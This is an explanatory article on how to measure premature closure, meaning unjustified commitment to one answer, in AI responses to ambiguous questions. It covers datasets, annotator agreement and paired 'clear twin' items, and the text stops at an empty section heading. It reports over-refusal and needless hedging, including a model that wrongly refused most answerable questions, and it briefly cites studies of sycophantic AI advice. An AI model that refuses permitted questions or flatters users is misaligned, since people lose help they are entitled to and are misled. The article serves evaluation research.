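# Measuring premature closure in AI answers to ambiguous questions

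## What premature closure is and when a question is ambiguous

Premature closure is the error of committing to one verdict, reading or course of action when the available information does not justify it. The term comes from medicine, where it means settling on a diagnosis too early and no longer considering others. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because people ask these systems many questions without supplying enough facts to settle them.

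An employee writes that her supervisor has been cold in two meetings, for no stated reason, and asks whether she is reading too much into it. The supervisor may be unhappy with her work, short of sleep, or worried about a budget, and nothing in her message shows which explanation is right. A model that presents one of them as the explanation has closed prematurely, even if its guess is correct. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) used a very similar prompt in a study of three early-2025 models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash), which kept the uncertainty open in only 9 of 72 responses.

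### The term in medicine

In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave physicians, residents and medical students three case abstracts and asked them to list the patients' problems completely and precisely. Premature closure was frequent. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) applied a computer algorithm to real case records. In 24 of 35 cases, the diagnostic conclusion seemed unjustified in a way typical of premature closure. People at all levels of training made the error, other physicians accepted the conclusion without question, and it influenced later decisions about tests and treatment.

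*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined the causes of 100 diagnostic errors by internists. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases. The most common cause was premature closure, defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

Starting from known errors is a problem because knowing the outcome biases how people judge the reasoning. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, had 37 physicians read eight case workups and pick out the cognitive biases from a list. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a correct one. They also showed almost no agreement on which biases were present, with an agreement statistic of 0.000 to 0.044 for individual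 biases. Anyone who grades a language model for premature closure faces the same problem, and the solution is to judge the answer by the information the answerer had at the time. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) made this a rule for its annotators, who coded premature closure among other reasoning errors.

Most studies inferred premature closure from a wrong or incomplete result. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe it directly. They gave 58 medical students 12 cases, with a misleading detail at the start, at the end or not at all. An early misleading detail cut average accuracy from 0.27 to 0.11 (where 1 is fully correct) and reading time from 0.490 to 0.436 seconds per word. A late one also lowered accuracy but did not significantly change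 reading time. We would expect this pattern if students fixed on an early idea and skimmed the rest. Al Essa and colleagues concede that it is not proof, because students who read on only to confirm their first idea might also read faster, and because the instructions had told everyone to work quickly and that first impressions are often right.

Evaluators of language models usually have only the finished text, so they mostly use "premature closure" to describe what an answer commits to compared with what the user supplied. Determining whether the model considered alternatives before answering requires separate evidence.

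### The need for closure

Psychologists studying motivation describe a related idea, the need for cognitive closure. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), by Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster, defines it as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue, which varies from person to person and with the situation. The need works through urgency, the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, and permanence, the inclination to keep it for as long as possible. A short questionnaire measures the trait. In the version used in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, respondents rate how much they dislike uncertain situations or questions with many possible answers, and how relieved they feel after making a decision.

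Need for closure is a trait of people, and using the word "closure" for a model's answer does not imply that the model wants anything. The trait matters for language models because people rate their answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants evaluate AI responses over 18 interactions. Some responses were correct, some were deliberately false and, in most conditions, some were refusals. Participants liked correct answers best, then false ones, then refusals, even though they recognised the false ones as less accurate. Those with a higher need for closure gave refusing systems worse overall ratings, but on single responses they preferred definite answers no more strongly than other participants did.

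Developers use ratings of this kind to train and compare models, so a preference for definite answers can carry over to the models. It is less clear how much this applies to ambiguous questions. Nahar and colleagues used factual questions with known answers, and the refusals in their study were one-line statements with, at most, a brief reason. A reply that explains why a question is open and what would settle it might get much higher ratings.

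### Interpretive closure and ambiguity collapse

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the medical term to language models, defining it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty", and find it common in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "inappropriate". In a clinic the standard is safety, so commitment is inappropriate when the model should have asked a question, abstained or sent the patient to a doctor. Other settings need a more general standard. A workable one is whether the question was ambiguous, meaning that two or more answers remain reasonable given everything the answerer has been told.

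Yuan and colleagues use the term interpretive closure for interpersonal cases where a response turns an underdetermined situation into a definite account of what is going on, what the other person meant or what the user should do next. Closure is easy to miss in advice, which can assume an interpretation without stating it. For example, a model that tells the employee to apologise to her supervisor has adopted a reading of the coldness.

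*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a wider idea. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and selects one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about and settle meaning. For example, a hiring manager asks which applicant is the most "qualified", which could refer to productivity, leadership or fit with the team, and the model returns a name as if the question had a single correct answer. Cases where context makes one sense of a word clearly correct are not ambiguity collapse.

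People and institutions often fix the meaning of contested words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to single out models. First, models are cheap and always available, so any one habit of interpretation spreads widely. Second, users tend to take a model's polished reply as the answer, but might treat a friend's as one opinion to consider. Third, when a court or medical body settles a meaning, its decision has named authors, stated reasons and a route of appeal, which a chatbot's answer usually lacks.

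They also concede that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful at all, and that collapse is a concern only when it leads to one of the harms they list, such as hiding reasonable alternatives from the user. Anyone building a test should take this seriously, because users would be annoyed by a model that asked what "short" means whenever they wanted a short poem. Ambiguity collapse therefore only partly overlaps with premature closure. It concerns the choice between meanings, whether or not that choice does harm. Premature closure is limited to commitments that the information doesn't justify, but it also occurs when a question is clearly worded and facts are missing.

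### Five sources of ambiguity

A good answer depends on why the question is open. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Me Clarify* that linguists distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, underspecification and subjectivity, and that the borders between these are not always clear. For questions about other people and about right and wrong, it helps to distinguish five reasons a question can be open.

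Sometimes a question is ambiguous because the asker left out a fact. Whether to lend a brother money, for example, depends on whether the lender can afford to lose it. The lender knows whether they can, so a good response is to ask. But questions take up the asker's time, and Holter and colleagues argue that a system should ask only when the benefit of clarification outweighs the burden. A rough check is whether any plausible reply would change the advice. If only two or three replies are plausible, the model can skip the question and answer conditionally, saying that the loan makes sense if the lender could manage without ever getting the money back, but not otherwise.

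When a question's wording has several possible meanings, a good answer lists them and explains what follows from each. It can also say which meaning is more likely. For example, if a landlord has written that a tenant can stay "until June", the tenancy might end at the start of June or at the end. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, "harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm.

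Vague terms have one meaning with blurred edges. "Tall" is the stock example, since no particular height is where tallness starts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that even a careful definition can remove ambiguity while leaving vagueness in place. Listing senses of "long", for instance, doesn't settle whether two weeks is a long time to leave a friend's message unanswered. It is more helpful to state what the answer depends on (how often these two usually write, whether the message needed a reply) and to admit that the case is borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example where this was missing. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", as a state law required. The Bible is a borderline case under that description, and a bare yes or no hides this.

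A question can also be ambiguous because it depends on another person's motives, which the asker does not know. Yuan and colleagues included a scenario in their study only if the behaviour supported several plausible interpretations, nobody could directly verify the other person's intention at that moment, and the interpretations led to meaningfully different views of the relationship or different next steps. The third condition excludes ambiguities that make no difference to anyone. Asking the user for more detail may rule out some interpretations, but it will rarely establish which one is right. Usually, the best a model can do is set out the main interpretations, identify the most likely one with a level of confidence, and list what would change that assessment.

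A question can involve conflicting values even when everything else about it is clear. For example, a woman may have a job offer abroad and a father in poor health at home. Even if she described both in full detail, reasonable people would advise her differently because they weigh duty to parents and one's own life differently. A good answer states which value supports which choice. It may favor one choice if it explains how it weighs the values. The risk is that a model applies one weighing without mentioning it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models prompted to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups, although some plausible conceptions of fairness require attending to them.

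Real questions mix these kinds of ambiguity. The question about the supervisor's coldness is mainly about motive. But "cold" is also vague, and the employee may have left out that the supervisor was just as short with everybody else, which the AI could learn by asking one question.

### Three answers to the employee

A closed answer to her might be, "It sounds as though something in your recent work has disappointed your supervisor. Ask for a meeting this week and apologise before it gets worse." This advice is based on a single interpretation. Adding "probably" would barely help, since the advice makes sense only if that interpretation is correct.

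An open answer might be: "Two meetings don't tell you much. Your supervisor could be tired, under pressure you can't see, or unhappy with something you did. I lean slightly, maybe 60 to 40, towards a cause that has nothing to do with you, because you mention no criticism. Was your supervisor the same with your colleagues? If it goes on, you could ask whether there is anything you should be doing differently." This answer gives an opinion, and its advice is reasonable under every reading.

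An evasive answer might be, "Workplace relationships can be complicated, and there may be many reasons for someone's behaviour. Only you can decide what this means for you." The employee learns nothing from this answer, though none of it is false. It is a non-verdict, meaning a response that does not pick a side. A reply that asks for a fact that would settle the question, or that sets out the possible interpretations, is also a non-verdict, so a test that only counts non-verdicts would give all three the same score.

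An open answer can lean towards one reading without partly closing the question, because estimating how likely a reading is and deciding what to do about it are separate judgements. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) makes this distinction in its analysis of premature closure. A model's confidence in a claim should match how often such claims are correct, while its choice between answering, asking, abstaining and passing the case on should depend on the expected value of each option. Either can fail without the other. For example, a model may express low confidence and answer anyway because its way of deciding favours being responsive.

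Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. Let *p* = 0.6 be the probability that the coldness has nothing to do with the employee. Telling her to forget about it is worth 1 if that reading is right and −3 if it is wrong, since she then loses the chance to repair something. The expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Suggesting that she ask the supervisor the neutral question is worth 0.5 either way. So the model can rate the harmless reading as more likely, say so, and still be right not to treat it as settled. Telling her to forget about it is the better choice only when *p* − 3(1 − *p*) exceeds 0.5, that is, when *p* is above 0.875.

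If a wrong guess does no harm, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.5, so a model that is 60% confident in one reading should go ahead and answer. The short poem is an example. Because the threshold depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, no fixed level of confidence separates leaning toward a reading from premature closure.

The opposite error is to hedge everything. The 2026 taxonomy of clinical reasoning errors that includes premature closure also includes over-differentiating, which means listing too many possible diagnoses without ranking them. A similar fault appears in reasoning benchmarks. *ClosureBench* (2026) uses "closure" in the logical sense, where a record is treated as complete and anything absent from it is therefore false. Its "excessive ask" measure is the share of cases in which the model requests more information even though the source already rules something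 out.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which also uses logical tasks, measures both over-closure (a definite "no" that the evidence does not support) and under-closure ("unknown" when the evidence settles the question). Correcting one error can produce the other. With a plain prompt, all three tested models over-closed more than they under-closed. Letting them abstain reduced over-closure but increased under-closure. In an extreme case, on a factual benchmark that Nahar and colleagues describe, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (2024) had the lowest rate of false statements when it answered, but it wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

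A fair test needs two measures. The closure rate is the share of ambiguous questions on which a model commits to one side. The over-deferral rate is the share of clear questions on which it declines to answer or hedges needlessly. On a test with 50 questions of each kind, a model that commits on 40 ambiguous questions and hedges needlessly on 1 clear question has a closure rate of 80% and an over-deferral rate of 2%. A model that evades every question has rates of 0% and 100%, so it would look perfect if the test measured only the closure rate.

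### The basic tools

All of this requires a way to tell which questions are ambiguous and which answers commit. The usual way is to ask annotators, people who read each item and assign it a label from a fixed set. Suppose ten annotators read the employee's message and label the coldness as about her, not about her, or impossible to tell. Other groups of ten read altered versions. The counts below are made up.

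| What the message reports | About her | Not about her | Cannot tell | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor cold in two meetings | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.49 |
| Also sighed when her report came up | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1.30 |
| Also said the late report was the reason | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only that something "felt off" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The proportions in a row are that item's label distribution, which is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the original message. A gold label is the single answer that a dataset treats as correct, often the one most annotators chose. For the original message it would be "cannot tell", even though half the annotators chose something else. If the researchers had not offered "cannot tell", and the five annotators who chose it had not answered, the gold label would have been "not about her", by three votes to two. A model that gave the other answer would then have been marked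 wrong.

Entropy measures the spread of a distribution as a single number, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each label's proportion and the sum is over all labels. Labels that nobody chose contribute nothing. For the original message, the three terms are 0.46, 0.52 and 0.50, which gives 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three labels. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees.

The last two rows show why entropy is not the same as ambiguity. Both have zero entropy, but in one the supervisor has explained the coldness and the question is closed, while in the other all ten annotators agree that the question is open. High entropy can also mislead, because annotators disagree when they are careless too.

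Cohen's kappa measures how well two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people sort 20 model answers into "closed" and "open", and each calls 16 of them closed. They agree on 14 closed answers and 2 open ones, so their agreement is 16/20, or 0.80. If each had instead labeled answers at random, calling 80% of them closed, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each annotator had called 10 answers closed and 10 open, with the same 16 agreements, the expected chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction matters in this field because models give closed answers so often that two graders can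 look reliable just by saying "closed" nearly every time.

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that classifies or scores another model's answers according to written criteria called a rubric. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the rubric's own words are open to interpretation, and that the judge has to pick a meaning for them. For example, a rubric might count an answer as closed if it "commits to one explanation". One reader would say that "I'd lean slightly towards a cause that has nothing to do with you" meets this criterion and another would not, but a judge that must return a single label will hide that disagreement.

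## Choosing ambiguous questions and clear ones to compare them with

Several published datasets contain both the ambiguous and the clear questions needed to test for premature closure. Most were built to study language understanding or moral judgement, so a confident answer to a question labelled "ambiguous" is not always a mistake.

### Unclear wording and missing facts

Many studies take their items from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a set of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When a worker found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as few words as possible. One question was when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so one rewrite is about the premiere and another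 is about the cinema release.

A question labeled "clear" in AmbigQA may have a second reading that nobody found. In the development and test portions, two workers searched separately for answers to each question, and a third reviewed their work. They found several answers for more than half of the questions. The two workers often found different answers, scoring 60.8 out of 100 on a measure of overlap. In the training portion, where one worker searched alone, only 47% of questions were marked ambiguous, presumably because one person misses some readings.

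Some questions labelled ambiguous are also mislabelled, at least for this purpose. AmbigQA treats a question with several answers as ambiguous, but Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, point out that several answers can all be true. The location of the oldest bristlecone pine can be given correctly as a peak, a state or a country, and a model that names only the state has not ruled out the other two. Lee and colleagues found 206 such questions. They propose that a question is ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" meets this condition, because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state.

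AmbiEnt uses pairs of sentences instead of questions. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 pairs and recorded whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They counted a pair as ambiguous if more than one of these labels was plausible, which was true of 35.2%. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each has a different spouse. The researchers wrote or selected 142 pairs, and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, generated the rest. Two linguistics students annotated each generated pair, and one of the researchers merged their annotations. Few people ask a chatbot whether one sentence contradicts another, so AmbiEnt is more useful as a catalogue of ambiguous wordings than as a ready-made test of premature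 closure.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range, with about 12,000 queries in eight categories. Most of the queries come from earlier datasets, including AmbigQA, and GPT-4 wrote or labelled some. Five linguistic experts checked the labels. Four of the categories concern missing facts. For example, "Tell me how to reach New York" leaves out the starting point. Another category asks about invented things. Whether those queries are ambiguous depends on what information a model has, so they don't belong in a closure test.

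Lee and colleagues disagree with CLAMBER about open-ended requests. They say CLAMBER's categories would mark "How should I organize my desk?" as missing personal details, while their own rule counts it as clear because the usual suggestions are compatible with each other. A closure test should use their rule for such requests, because a model that suggests a paper tray without first asking about the desk has done no harm.

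The first results on these datasets are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's attempts to spell out the readings of AmbiEnt items, compared with 90% of the dataset's own. In 2024, the best of five models on CLAMBER, GPT-3.5, told ambiguous queries from clear ones with an average accuracy of 54%. Newer models have done far better on some tasks. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet found between 88% and 96% of the ambiguities planted in business tasks. Every task contained three ambiguities, though, so these scores do not show how often the models would wrongly report one in a clear task. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models still struggle to detect ambiguous Chinese sentences, even when reasoning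 step by step, and that newer or larger models are not always better at it.

### Moral questions

Researchers often take moral questions from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes posted there between November 2018 and April 2019, and used a program to extract 626,714 verdicts from the comments. In one anecdote, the writer told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven commenters who gave a verdict sided with the writer.

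SCRUPLES supplies the tally of verdicts for each anecdote, but whoever builds the test has to decide how divided a vote must be for the anecdote to count as ambiguous. The median anecdote has only eight verdicts, so the tally is a rough guide. If a community were split exactly in half, eight randomly chosen members would divide 6 to 2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time. One way around this is to take only the extremes. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) started with 3,272 recent posts from the forum and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most.

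*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a set of 680 "high-ambiguity" and 687 "low-ambiguity" written scenarios, each with a short context and two possible actions. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them.

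Scherrer and colleagues checked the two halves differently. For the low-ambiguity half, GPT-4 generated the scenarios, three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the researchers dropped the scenarios that a majority found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity half, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios by hand, used an older model to expand the set to 2,000, and reviewed the results themselves, so nobody outside the team confirmed that these scenarios were ambiguous. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that, even in the high-ambiguity half, one action fits common sense better than the other. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer and must either drive away or kill the severely injured animal to end its pain, a choice many people would not find difficult.

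This doubt affects how we should read newer results. In 2023, most of the 28 models that Scherrer and colleagues tested were uncertain on the high-ambiguity half of the scenarios, although GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a few others had clear preferences. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the same scenarios to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nineteen leaned towards the action that follows the moral rule, and newer releases mostly leaned further. Models have become more prone to premature closure if the scenarios are really open, but they may only have learned common sense if most people would also follow the rule. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios and classed each scenario as favouring one action, favouring the other, or ambiguous. The model that agreed best with the survey matched it on 13 of the 20.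 That suggests that the models' preferences don't just reflect people's, but 20 scenarios are too few to be confident.

### What the forum's five verdicts add

Commenters on Am I the Asshole can give one of five verdicts. In the SCRUPLES development data, they blamed the other person in 54.4% of verdicts, the asker in 29.8%, everyone in 4.8% and no one in 8.9%. They asked for more information in the remaining 2.1%.

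The most useful labels for a closure test are "no one at fault" and "more information needed", which most datasets of moral questions lack. "No one at fault" is a definite judgement that both people behaved acceptably. Commenters who choose "more information needed" withhold a verdict and often name the missing fact, which an evaluator can use to write a clear version of the question. The low share of these requests probably understates how often facts are missing, since a commenter who notices a gap can still guess.

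Many studies keep only two verdicts, which can make an open question look clear. Suppose 20 people comment on a post. Eight say no one is at fault, six blame the other person, four want more information and two blame the asker. No verdict has a majority. A study that keeps only "asker at fault" and "other person at fault" records six votes to two, which looks like 75% agreement that the asker was in the right. If it also counts "no one at fault" as a vote for the asker, it records 14 to 2.

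Both practices are common. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), which draws on more than 7 million verdicts, merges "no one at fault" with "other person at fault" and "everyone at fault" with "asker at fault". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses two verdicts and treats the top comment's verdict as correct, so a post that divided commenters can get the same label as a unanimous one. That may be good enough for a study of flattery, which needs posts whose writers were in the wrong, but it removes the information about disagreement that a closure test needs.

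It is better to collect all five verdicts and merge them later if an analysis requires it. People do apply broad categories more consistently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two people sort 100 pieces of AI advice into the five verdicts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57, and it rose to 0.76 when the only question was whether the advice blamed the asker. But the same study found that models' verdicts were least stable where no one was to blame, so merging hides the cases that most need examining.

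### Real posts, written scenarios and leaked answers

Unlike most scenarios written for tests, real posts contain the irrelevant details, gaps and self-justification that chatbots have to deal with. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects that typical moral vignettes point out the morally relevant features in advance, so they cannot show whether a model would pick those features out of a longer account. It adds that few studies test whether models recognise that they need more information. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes MoralChoice scenarios as having one short sentence of context, and forum posts as longer and more complex.

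The drawback of real posts is that evaluators can't control what makes them ambiguous. A divided vote on a long post might reflect a missing fact, a clash of values or a few careless readers, and an evaluator has to work out which before writing a clear version. A reasonable compromise is to write new, shorter accounts of situations from real posts, keeping a few irrelevant details.

Forum posts are also one-sided, since the person asking is a party to the conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how the way a story is told affects the verdict, using 2,939 posts and four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B). Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of 4% to 13% that changed when the models were simply asked again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, even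 though two reviewers who checked 100 altered posts agreed that the core conflict was intact in all of them. Some retellings used a neutral third person, while others kept the first person and removed the forum's jargon, so one-sidedness is probably not the only cause of the changes.

Most items in a closure test should be one-sided accounts, like the employee's message about her cold supervisor. People ask for advice this way, and the question is often open because the other person's side is missing. Rewriting some items neutrally is still useful. If a model closes on the employee's version but not on "An employee noticed that a supervisor was cold in two meetings", it is probably adopting the asker's perspective.

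The more serious problem with published items is contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test material. AmbigQA, SCRUPLES and MoralChoice have been public for years, and if an item comes from a forum post, the training data may also have included the comments. A model will sound confident about a contested case if it has memorized that most commenters blamed the mother-in-law, but careful if it has memorized that a dataset lists the case as ambiguous. Contamination can therefore raise or lower the closure rate, so we cannot correct for it by assuming that scores are too good.

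One defence is to use recent material, as Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did when they took posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with the training data of the models they tested. This works only for a while, because models released in late 2026 may well have trained on those posts. Another defence is to disguise the source. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini retell forum posts and kept the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. But a model that fails to identify the forum could still have memorised the story, and retelling a story can change the verdict. New items that the evaluator keeps private are the safest choice, but someone has to write them.

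### Writing an ambiguous item

Yuan and colleagues include a scenario only if at least two readings fit the facts, the text does not settle which is right, and the choice between them changes what the asker should do. A writer can turn these conditions into a procedure, which would have the following steps for the employee's message.

1. Write down the facts and then the readings. The facts are that the supervisor was cold in two meetings and gave no reason. It is tempting to list tiredness, budget worries and dissatisfaction with her work as three readings, but all three could be true at once, so they fail the test that Lee and colleagues propose. "The coldness has something to do with her" and "it has nothing to do with her" cannot both be true.

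2. Check every fact against every reading. If the message mentioned that she had missed a deadline that morning, it would favour the first reading. The writer should then remove the deadline or add something of similar weight on the other side.

3. Write the best advice for someone who knew which reading was true. If the coldness is about her work, she should find out what went wrong and fix it. If it isn't, she should let it go. If the best advice came out the same, the item would be useless. A fallback that suits both readings, such as asking the supervisor the neutral question, does not disqualify the item, since a good answer needs something to recommend.

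4. Show the item to people who have not seen the list of readings, and ask them what might be going on. Min and colleagues found that many ambiguities in AmbigQA became apparent only after a search, so the writer's own list is likely to be incomplete.

The third step also works for unclear wording. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) defines a question as ambiguous if it has distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. One example is a request to a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and the two searches return different films.

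Small remarks by the asker can push models toward one answer without adding evidence. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", models blamed the narrator more often. The employee's question about whether she is "reading too much into it" is such a remark. It can stay, because people do write like that, but it should appear in every version of the item.

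### Adding one fact to make a clear twin

A clear twin is a copy of an ambiguous item with one added fact that settles the question. For the employee, the added sentence could be "Afterwards my supervisor told me it was because my report was late." Everything else stays the same, including her closing question. A model should now tell her that the coldness was about the report and suggest what to do about it.

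She needs a second twin whose added facts support the opposite answer, such as "Afterwards my supervisor apologised to the whole team and said it was a migraine." If the answer to every clear item were "yes, it's about you", a model that always gave that answer would score perfectly on those items without using the added facts.

The added fact has to settle the question, and writers can easily misjudge whether it does. In the made-up counts given earlier, for instance, the supervisor's sigh left the annotators divided. In a real survey, Sauter and Schirmer added details that usually sway moral judgement, such as making the person in danger a relative instead of a stranger. Each kind of detail moved people's choices by only 8 to 12 percentage points on average, which would leave most divided questions divided.

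There is good evidence that the right addition can remove an ambiguity. When Liu and colleagues had nine crowdworkers label ambiguous items from AmbiEnt, agreement was close to chance (Fleiss's kappa of 0.12). Kappa rose to 0.67 when the workers labelled rewrites that each allowed only one reading. For example, the workers judged whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts the claim that the two are not a couple. Five said the sentence did not settle the matter, and four said it contradicted the claim. All nine chose "contradicts" once the sentence said that John and Anna were married to each other. The workers still split 7 to 2 on the rewrite that said only that both were married, so human readers should check the clear twins as well as the ambiguous originals.

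AmbigQA already includes clear versions of its ambiguous questions, because its workers wrote one for each answer. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) pairs the original questions with these rewrites. For example, it pairs "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" with a version that specifies the NBA game. An ambiguous question can have several rewrites, and Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, counted 2,460 for 575 questions. An evaluator should use the same number of rewrites for each question or average the results across each question's rewrites. Otherwise, the questions with the most readings will have too much weight in the results for clear questions.

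The writer has to adapt the method to the source of the ambiguity. If a landlord has written that a tenant can stay "until June", the writer can change this to "until 30 June" in the twin. Conflicts of values are harder to handle, because no fact shows how much weight duty to a parent deserves. For the woman with a job offer abroad and a father in poor health at home, the writer can remove the conflict by adding that the company will let her work from her home town.

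The ambiguous and clear questions in MoralChoice, such as those about assisted suicide and stopping for a pedestrian, differ in subject and emotional weight as well as in ambiguity. If a model hesitates over the first and not the second, it may be responding to the difficulty of the question, or it may just be cautious about suicide. When two versions of a question differ by a single sentence, their subject can't explain a difference in the answers. Their length still could, so the writer can add an irrelevant sentence to the ambiguous version, such as one about where the meetings took place, to make the lengths similar.

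### Reading a closure rate

A model's closure rate of 60% means little by itself, as the invented results below illustrate. They cover 50 ambiguous questions and one clear twin of each.

| Model | Commits on ambiguous questions | Commits on clear twins | Closure rate | Over-deferral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 60% | 2% |
| B | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 70% |

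Model A holds back much more often when the deciding fact is missing, so it responds to ambiguity, though not enough. Model B commits equally often with and without the fact, so its 60% reflects how much it tends to hedge in general. Model C hesitates more when the deciding fact is included, possibly because the added facts mention something that makes it cautious, such as illness. A simple summary is the share of clear twins on which the model commits minus its closure rate, which gives 38 percentage points for A, 0 for B and −30 for C.

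Twins also let the evaluator compare answers within each pair. Model B held back on 20 ambiguous questions and 20 clear ones. If these belong to the same 20 pairs, the model is reacting to the topic and ignoring the evidence. If they belong to different pairs, it may be hedging at random. The most informative count is the number of pairs in which a model holds back on the ambiguous version and answers the clear one correctly.

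Real models differ in these ways. Su and Cardie asked ten models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous. Most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but did worse on the clear ones, because they labeled too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly identifying about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

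Models that reason before answering can also be too quick to treat sentences as ambiguous. *Correct-Detect* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and similar sentences in which it could refer to only one. With one prompt, o3 detected 73% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 42% of the clear ones correctly; with another, those figures were 84% and 36%.

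The same caution applies when an evaluator counts something other than verdicts. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list the plausible clarifications of AmbigQA questions. The model listed an average of 5.37 for ambiguous questions and 2.99 for clear ones, so the first number alone doesn't show that it had noticed the ambiguity. Many of these were the same clarification in different words. After the researchers grouped them by meaning, the averages fell to 2.75 for ambiguous questions and 1.41 for clear ones.

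## Collecting human judgements and telling disagreement from error

After someone writes an ambiguous question and clear versions of it, other people need to confirm which are ambiguous and which are clear. If these annotators disagree about a question, it may have several reasonable answers, or some annotators may have misread it. Dataset builders long assumed that disagreement meant error. The studies that challenged this assumption also supplied most of the methods for distinguishing ambiguity from misreading.

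### How disagreement became information

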